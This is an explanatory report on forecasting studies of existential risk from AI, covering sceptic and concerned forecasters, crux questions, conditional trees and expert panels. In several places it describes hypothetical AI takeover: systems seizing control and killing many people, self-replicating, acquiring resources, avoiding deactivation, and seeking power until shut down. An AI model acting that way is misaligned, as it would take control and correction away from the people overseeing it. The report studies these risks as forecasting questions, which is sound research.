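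The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views before looking for cruxes. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

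| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by five percentage points, almost entirely because concerned participants lowered their estimates. Six of them did so, but three of the six said their reason was how policymakers and the public had responded to recent AI progress. Only one mentioned something like an argument from the debate, namely a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

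Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. The groups might misunderstand each other's arguments, expect different events by 2030, expect different events much later, or disagree about something more basic than AI.

### A narrow definition of catastrophe

The study counted only human extinction or a lasting collapse as an existential catastrophe. A collapse qualified if it began before 2100 and, for at least a million years, kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million.

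The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), thought the study's definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He expected the economy to grow enormously after a takeover and the AI systems to keep some people alive. The systems might kill hundreds of millions of people while seizing control, then leave the survivors a billionth of all resources, which could still support a very large population. The systems might also gain legal rights and slowly acquire most of the world's wealth without killing anyone. Neither outcome would meet the definition.

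Josh Rosenberg replied that the institute had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, but had struggled to write clear criteria for a permanent dystopia or the loss of humanity's potential. Its concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse covered enough of the risk. He also pointed out that the study had asked for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group, so the disagreement was not mainly about whether a few people would survive. This answers only part of Greenblatt's objection, because some of his scenarios involve no mass killing.

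### Whether the groups understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides. The sceptics summarised the case for concern largely as the concerned group did, saying that progress is fast, alignment is hard, and competition makes developers careless. The concerned group summarised the sceptics' case equally well. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, although three of the 11 concerned participants were not.

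Alex Lawsen, who took part, noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the first claim on that group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. This is also Soares's objection to Carlsmith's chain. A participant the study calls Teshi had described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. Some of the sceptics may have known the individual arguments for concern without seeing how much depended on whether survival or catastrophe requires more conditions.

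Even so, a lack of time or effort can't explain much of the gap. The sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group and hardly changed their estimates. It is less clear how much this counts against the arguments for AI risk. Lawsen pointed out that failing to persuade superforecasters chosen for their scepticism is very different from failing to persuade a random sample. Sanders agreed that the selection mattered but thought the result was still somewhat informative, since a closer look could have exposed flaws in the sceptics' early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points.

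### Measuring how much an answer would change someone's mind

To test whether the groups disagreed about the near future, the institute looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would affect people's estimates for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Forecasters spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four that the institute worked out in more detail. (One of the four, about economic growth, ran to 2070.)

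For each question, forecasters gave the probability of the event, C, and the probability of catastrophe, U, if the event happens. The probability of catastrophe if the event does not happen follows from those two numbers and the forecaster's overall estimate:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] ÷ [1 − P(C)]

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, their estimate must rise to (25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) ÷ 0.8, or 29.7%.

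The value of information is the average size of the change, weighted by how likely each answer is. The institute measured the change from an old probability q to a new one p with a standard formula, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals q:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

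With logarithms to base 10, the fall to 6.2% has a size of 0.0536 and the rise to 29.7% a size of 0.0025. The value of information is therefore:

0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

A question whose answer would settle whether the catastrophe will happen has the highest possible value for this person, 0.244. The crux has about 5% of that value, which is typical of the study. The median for participants' own best questions was 5.3% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. Percentages make the groups comparable, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little uncertainty to remove, so their maximum is only 0.0034.

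An event can therefore be alarming without being a good crux. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave this only a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

### Why the best shared crux would close only 5% of the gap

The institute also measured how much an answer would be expected to reduce the disagreement between two people, which it called the value of discrimination. If their probabilities are a and b, their disagreement is:

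J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

Value of discrimination = J now − [w × J if C happens + (1 − w) × J if it doesn't]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, based on the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should end up closer together, and a negative result means they should end up further apart.

The best shared crux was whether the evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find dangerous capabilities in leading AI models by the end of 2030. The models would need to be able to devise ways of copying themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The institute compared every sceptic with every concerned participant. In 49 of the resulting 121 pairs, one of the two versions of this question was expected to reduce disagreement the most. No other question ranked first in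 more than seven pairs.

The study's example is a pair whose percentage reduction was the median for this question, with the invented names Blake and Yael.

| Probability of catastrophe | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If an evaluator finds the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

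Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which combine to 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. By the logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35% of their disagreement. (Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7 points and report a fall of 1.2.)

The reduction is small partly because, as Carlsmith noted about the superforecaster panel, a person's possible later estimates must average out to their current one. For Yael:

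0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%

Yael's expected estimate falls only when the calculation replaces Yael's 31.5% with the compromise of 22.2%. So a good shared crux is a question whose answer two people predict differently but would interpret the same way. In one of the study's invented examples, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and at less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning the answer would remove more than 99% of their disagreement.

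The evaluator question meets only the first condition. The median sceptic gave the finding a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%, but if the finding were made, their estimates of catastrophe would still be 1% and 25%. Most of their disagreement must therefore be about what would happen once AI had such capabilities. Much of the doubt among Good Judgment's superforecasters was also about this step, as their 5% estimate for disempowerment shows.

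If the question does bring the groups closer, it will most likely be because evaluators don't find the capabilities and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if evaluators did find them, but they think this is unlikely. They couldn't consistently think otherwise, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%.

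Concerned participants also disagreed about whether the finding should make them more or less worried. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others would have found it reassuring, because it would show that evaluators could catch such capabilities in time.

### Questions that mattered to only one group

The table gives median answers for some of the other questions. The medians in each row come from different people, so they need not be consistent with one another.

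| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | Sceptics | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
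| | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 23.8% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | Sceptics | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | Sceptics | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| | Concerned | 10% | 20% | 23.8% |

Among the questions due by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubted that this was simple deference, because if people whose reasoning you respect have changed their views by 2030, something surprising has probably happened that would persuade you too. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their own views at all. One wrote that these researchers didn't convince them now, so they weren't sure they should follow if the researchers changed their minds.

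Answering that question would be expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would lower that estimate to 15% if the researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. The sceptic would stay at one in a billion either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't become less worried, so the most likely result was that Riley would move further from the sceptic.

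Some commonly debated questions had no value for the median member of either group. These included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing before companies deploy AI. A few participants explained that growth might mean either that AI was under control or that it was becoming dangerously capable.

Events since 2023 bear on several of the questions. AI has solved novel mathematical problems, which both groups had thought unlikely by 2030. In May 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. Going by the groups' median forecasts, this should make the sceptics very slightly more worried and the concerned group slightly less worried.

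The alignment researchers do not seem to be moving towards lower estimates. Paul Christiano, one of the five, told an audience in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*. The question requires three of the five, so he can't settle it alone. If it resolves negatively, the groups should disagree more. The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments for testing. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

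Participants may react to such events differently than they predicted. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two deadly AI incidents, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the incidents happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, so the incidents went from raising their estimate to lowering it. Concerned participants had also often expected new AI policies to change their estimates very little, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of the political response to AI. Each group had only 11 people, so the rankings of most questions could easily be due to chance.

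The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that no single event by 2030 would bring the groups' views together. It gives weaker evidence about combinations of events, because the institute didn't ask forecasters how they would respond to them.

### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute extended the deadline and added less extreme outcomes. It asked about a set of disasters that included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI making life so bad that people's average rating of their own lives falls below 4 out of 10.

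| Probability of at least one such outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

The concerned group expected that any such disaster would probably come before 2100. If humanity reached 2100 without one, the group's medians imply only about a 6% to 8% chance of one later. The sceptics' medians imply about 25% to 35%, so they were considerably more pessimistic about later centuries.

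Both groups thought AI would probably become highly capable by 2100. The sceptics put the chance that it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by then at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

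Sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as self-driving cars had shown, and physical skills might take much longer to develop than cognitive ones. AI might also run out of useful training data. Sceptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely deployed, because of cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

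These answers are good evidence that the groups disagreed about how quickly capable AI would gain power over the world. They are weaker evidence that the groups agreed about the eventual danger, because 30% and 40% may refer to different disasters. For the period before 2100, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did, at 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI in ways that make life much worse. Greenblatt also found the displacement question hard to interpret, since it could include a future in which people willingly follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well.

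Participants disagreed about whether AI would transform the economy and, separately, about whether such a transformation would be dangerous. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Those who found it reassuring argued that AI could contribute so much only if people had learned to control it.

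### Distrust of arguments with many steps

The fourth explanation was that the groups reasoned differently about unfamiliar events in general. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent, since humans had driven many large mammals extinct.

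Three sceptics said they disagreed with the other group mainly because extinction would need a long series of things to go wrong. One described a causal chain in which every step needed one of the worst possible outcomes. Carlsmith's argument has this structure. Other sceptics objected to relying on theory at all. An AI system that actually sought power would have impressed them more than an argument that AI systems would do so, and a more careful set of premises would not have done much to persuade them.

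In the discussion under *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, David Mathers, a superforecaster who had taken part in the earlier tournament, doubted that this was a general difference in worldview. To show that it was, someone would have to check whether the concerned group also trusted long arguments about other subjects. If the group trusted them only about AI, it might be making an exception for an idea it was attached to.

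Sanders suggested that the difference came from the positions themselves. AI has never come close to wiping out humanity, so a sceptic can point to the past, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain how it would happen. Mathers thought this was probably right but didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. He was more persuaded by a short argument that creating agents more powerful than ourselves could end with them in charge.

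One concerned participant likewise denied that the case was complicated, arguing that people were trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, that they seemed to be making progress, and that they didn't know how to control what it would want. So even the number of steps in the argument is disputed. Carlsmith's six premises include these points, but someone who finds the short version convincing may see no need to estimate each premise separately.

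### Conditional trees

The institute had also been testing a way to get better questions from experts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. A conditional tree starts with a person's current estimate of the probability of an outcome, here AI-caused extinction by 2100, defined as in the persuasion tournament. It then branches on whether particular events happen, and the estimate changes along each branch.

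Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer asked for an overall estimate, then for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would noticeably change that estimate. Assuming that event had happened, they looked for another by about 2050, and then for one by about 2070. The institute promised $1,000 to interviewees who supplied one of the most valuable questions. Fifteen of the 21 experts named a sign that alignment was going well or badly, and one proposed the development of advanced, planning, strategically aware AI as Carlsmith defined it.

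Staff turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters, all sceptics from the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each. The institute used their answers, along with guesses by people who knew the concerned experts' views well, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on the shorter list, and 11 concerned experts answered random selections from it. The table gives the average value of information for some of these questions, as a percentage of the maximum.

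| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
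| By 2030, experts think an extinction-level pathogen will be feasible and cheap | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, nobody has built an aligned AGI | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| *From a public platform:* AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The superforecasters responded most to visible harm, while the experts' highest-scoring question was about alignment. Questions about 2050 to 2070 were also much more informative to the experts, averaging 5.9%, than questions about 2030, which averaged 0.6%. If the experts are right about this, waiting until 2030 will do little to settle the debate for them.

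With so few people, one person's opinion can decide a question's score. One superforecaster put the chance of AI shutting people out of ordinary life at only 0.5%, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question scored 25% of the maximum for that person, and only about 0.5% on average for the other seven.

McCaslin and colleagues then used the superforecasters' ratings to compare 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. Among questions due later, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

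The way the questions were selected probably contributed as much to the result as the interviews did. The institute had chosen most of the 13 because forecasters or their stand-ins had already found them informative, while it chose the platforms' questions for their popularity. The two interview questions it picked at random from the lower half of the ranking scored 0.26% and 0.02%, about the same as the popular ones. The experts rated only two popular questions, and they ranked one of them, about AI matching human intelligence, third out of 13.

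The interviews brought up subjects that the platforms had neglected. Harm caused by AI made up 20% of the topics in the institute's questions but 7% of those on the platforms, where a larger share concerned AI capabilities and investment. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments may also be focusing too much on capabilities and investment if their main concern is existential risk, though they call their evidence for the experts' views weak.

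To build a full tree, seven of the superforecasters considered four events together: AI shutting people out of ordinary life, cheap extinction-level pathogens, a million deaths, and the shutdown of a power-seeking system. Each event either happens or doesn't, which makes 16 combinations. The forecasters gave each combination a probability and estimated the risk of extinction within it. Their overall estimate is the sum over all the combinations:

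P(U) = P(combination 1) × P(U | combination 1) + … + P(combination 16) × P(U | combination 16)

Unlike Carlsmith's chain, a tree automatically includes the routes to catastrophe in which some of the events don't happen. It also shows how the events combine to affect the risk, which the adversarial collaboration could not. The superforecasters' average estimate of the risk was 0.94%. It would be about 11 times as high if all four events happened, and about a third as high if none did.

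That 0.94% was much higher than the 0.25% the superforecasters had given in July 2023. Two of the seven had raised their estimates by early 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether AI progress or the exercise, which broke the question into parts, had made these two sceptics more worried.

In August 2024 the institute put the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators on a public platform and invited anyone to forecast how each indicator would affect the risk (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* proposes going further by taking another person's whole decomposition and filling in your own probabilities. Good Judgment's superforecasters had done this with Carlsmith's premises, but Carlsmith was not asked in any of these exercises to fill in a tree that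 the sceptics had drawn.

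## Forecasts conditional on the speed of AI progress, 2026

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a much larger group using a much simpler tree, which branched only once, on how fast AI advances up to 2030. The respondents belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute has surveyed roughly every month since June 2025. Surveying the same people repeatedly lets the institute see who changes their mind and, on short-term questions, who turns out to be right.

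### Who sits on the panel

The institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so its staff went looking for them instead of choosing among applicants. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe four groups:

- computer scientists, mostly highly cited authors and the writers of top-rated conference papers
- economists, including leading authors on AI and technology
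- industry staff who had contributed to leading AI models or worked at well-funded AI companies
- researchers at institutions that shape AI policy

Staff also invited the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. Their lists held about 4,000 names, and 339 experts took part, fewer than one in ten. To correct for this, staff weighted the answers so that the panel matched their original list in age, experience, education, links to effective altruism and several other respects. The weighting barely changed the results, which is reassuring, but it can't correct for differences of opinion between those who took part and those with similar backgrounds who didn't.

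The panel also has about 60 superforecasters, whom the institute found through Good Judgment, and about 1,400 members of the American public. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute pays people partly for accuracy, but only on questions that resolve soon enough to score.

### Catastrophe after slow or rapid progress

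The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its questions included the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe, again meaning that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Forecasters answered for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

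The conditional medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the unconditional medians come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | If progress to 2030 is slow | No condition | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
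| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary of the survey gives these medians only for experts, so it doesn't show how far superforecasters differ from experts on catastrophe, or whether the two groups disagree about how fast AI will progress or about how dangerous it is.

The table amounts to a chain with two steps, how fast AI advances and how dangerous it is at that speed. LEAP's earlier surveys also described a moderate scenario, and with all three the rule is:

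P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe | slow) + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe | moderate) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe | rapid)

Anyone who accepts the expert medians for 2100 (2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress), and puts the risk after moderate progress somewhere in between, must put the overall risk of catastrophe between 2% and 10%. Two such people can therefore differ by at most a factor of five, and only if one is certain that progress will be slow and the other that it will be rapid. Suppose Dana gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, Emil gives them 10%, 30% and 60%, and both put the risk after moderate progress at 5%. Their overall estimates are 3.7% and 7.7%, which differ by only about a factor of two even though Dana and Emil disagree strongly about how fast AI will progress.

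Even the maximum is smaller than the almost sixfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters in 2022. Disagreement about the danger of AI has no such limit, because a sceptic can put the risk after rapid progress at 1% or at one in a million.

The limit applies only to disagreement about the years before 2030. The 2% includes the possibility that AI advances slowly until then and very quickly afterwards. Someone who expected slow progress all century would presumably give a lower figure. This may also be why rapid progress multiplies the risk by 12.5 for 2030 but only by five for 2050 and 2100.

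The medians are fairly consistent with one another. In LEAP's first survey, the average expert expected 28% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been slow, and 23% to say that it had been rapid. With these shares as rough probabilities, the three figures for 2100 agree if the risk after moderate progress is about 4.4%. But the shares are a loose substitute for probabilities, because a person who feels sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute at first reported the shares as probabilities, and changed the wording after readers pointed out the difference.

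These forecasts also don't imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of forecasting the economy on the assumption that the Democrats win an election. They might win *because* the economy is already bad, so a gloomy forecast would not mean that electing them harms the economy. Similarly, rapid progress may be more likely if companies race each other and neglect safety, and some of the extra risk would then come from the neglect.

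Forecasters on both sides thought speed itself matters, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and about two-thirds if it is rapid. Speed made much less difference to forecasts of ordinary harm. Experts expected reported American cybercrime losses in 2031 to be about 52% higher after rapid progress than after slow.

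### Where experts and superforecasters agree

The institute has published both groups' medians for several other questions from the eighth and ninth surveys.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| The US, the UK or the EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% |
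| Most LEAP panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year when they do, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |

The superforecasters were slightly more likely than the experts to expect a serious accident or attack. The public, at 35%, was much less likely to expect one. The superforecasters and the experts both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

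This is a much lower threshold than Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires ten times as much damage and AI systems that seek power. But the forecasts show that superforecasters don't doubt AI can do great harm. Any AI catastrophe by 2050 would also count as a harm event, so the experts' medians of 2% for a catastrophe and 62% for a harm event imply only about a 3% chance of a catastrophe by then if there is a harm event. Most of the experts' doubt is about whether a harm event could become a catastrophe.

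Many sceptics in the earlier exercises had expected governments to respond in time. In this survey, both groups thought a formal restriction on a release was as likely as not by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a restriction on a release because Anthropic had already released both models.

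The question about AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median years assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Combined with the 80% chance that it will agree by then, the experts' medians give only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

### Why the figures don't show experts becoming less worried

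In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The LEAP experts' 5% is less than half that, but the two groups were made up of different people. Of the 2022 experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup. Of the people on the list LEAP's staff drew up, 14.3% had any link to effective altruism, even counting everyone whose work focuses on AI safety. The 2022 experts also spent months arguing with one another, while LEAP's experts fill in a survey. Either difference could have lowered the median even if no expert changed their mind.

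Repeated answers from the same people are much better evidence of change. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* covers the eighth survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question they had first seen about nine months earlier. They rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them.

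These averages include about 15% of participants who raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% who lowered it by more than a point. An AI that cures most diseases would score as highly as one that causes a disaster, so a higher number doesn't mean more fear. When the institute asked about AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years, 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

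### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Both groups had good reason to raise their expectations. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The table combines some of these comparisons with the panel's published medians.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
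| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance by 2040 (experts) | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI does with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
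| Share of work that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven open problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters still gave this only a 5% chance of happening in 2026 as of that summer.

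Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He thought readers would have done well to assume that whatever a company leader promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

He included his own mistakes as a member of the panel. He had given a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027. He blamed his early forecasts partly on misreading benchmark scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees the first and expects another two points will soon be far too low. He had also not known whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he had often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

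Todd chose the comparisons, and in March 2025 he had argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, so his ranking is less reliable than a score over a fixed list of questions. The misses also have a common cause, since one burst of progress in reasoning and mathematics would make many forecasts wrong at once. But nearly all the misses are in the same direction, as they were in the institute's 2025 accuracy study. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

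This record is a good reason to lower the probability of the slow scenario, although excelling at mathematics is still far from matching the best humans at physical work. It is much weaker evidence about danger. A reader who accepted the experts' conditional medians and became certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate for 2100 from 5% to 10%. To go higher, they would also have to decide that the experts had underestimated how dangerous such AI would be.

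### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes weekly forecasts of catastrophe made by AI models. It began on 11 September 2026 and uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score, with at most one model from each family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, then submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

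The published figure is the unweighted median, which for four forecasts is the average of the middle two. For the same kind of AI catastrophe that the panel had considered, the medians on 10 September were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two average 6% and neither exceeds 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Opus 5 was therefore well below the other three.

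The models' 6% is three times the LEAP experts' median and also higher than the 5% the experts gave assuming rapid progress. For 2100, the models' forecast is again higher than the experts' forecast assuming rapid progress, at 12.3% against 10%. Faster expected progress up to 2030 therefore can't explain the difference. Three of the four models' forecasts imply that the risk from very capable AI is at least nearly as high as the experts' forecasts imply, even if the models give it a 100% chance of arriving by 2030, and higher if they give it a lower chance.

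The institute also asks for forecasts that depend on how quickly AI improves. Each model first predicts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk assuming the score is higher or lower than its median prediction. In September, the median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score that it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, the forecast risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

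The experts' estimate of the risk by 2030 more than tripled, from 0.3% to 1%, when they assumed rapid progress. The two results are compatible, because six months of somewhat better test scores would be much less surprising than AI overtaking the best humans by 2030. The index has one advantage over LEAP's scenarios, which is that anyone can check the score in March 2027, while panelists may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true.

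Weekly forecasts can also reflect new events, but their trend can mislead because the group of models changes as developers release better ones. If a model with higher forecasts replaced Opus 5, the median could rise in a week when nothing had happened, just as the experts' median fell between 2022 and 2026 when the institute asked a new set of people.

### Whether to trust AI models on these questions

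The best argument for AI forecasters is their recent record on short-term questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all came from a single round in 2024, when people worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as those forecasts age.

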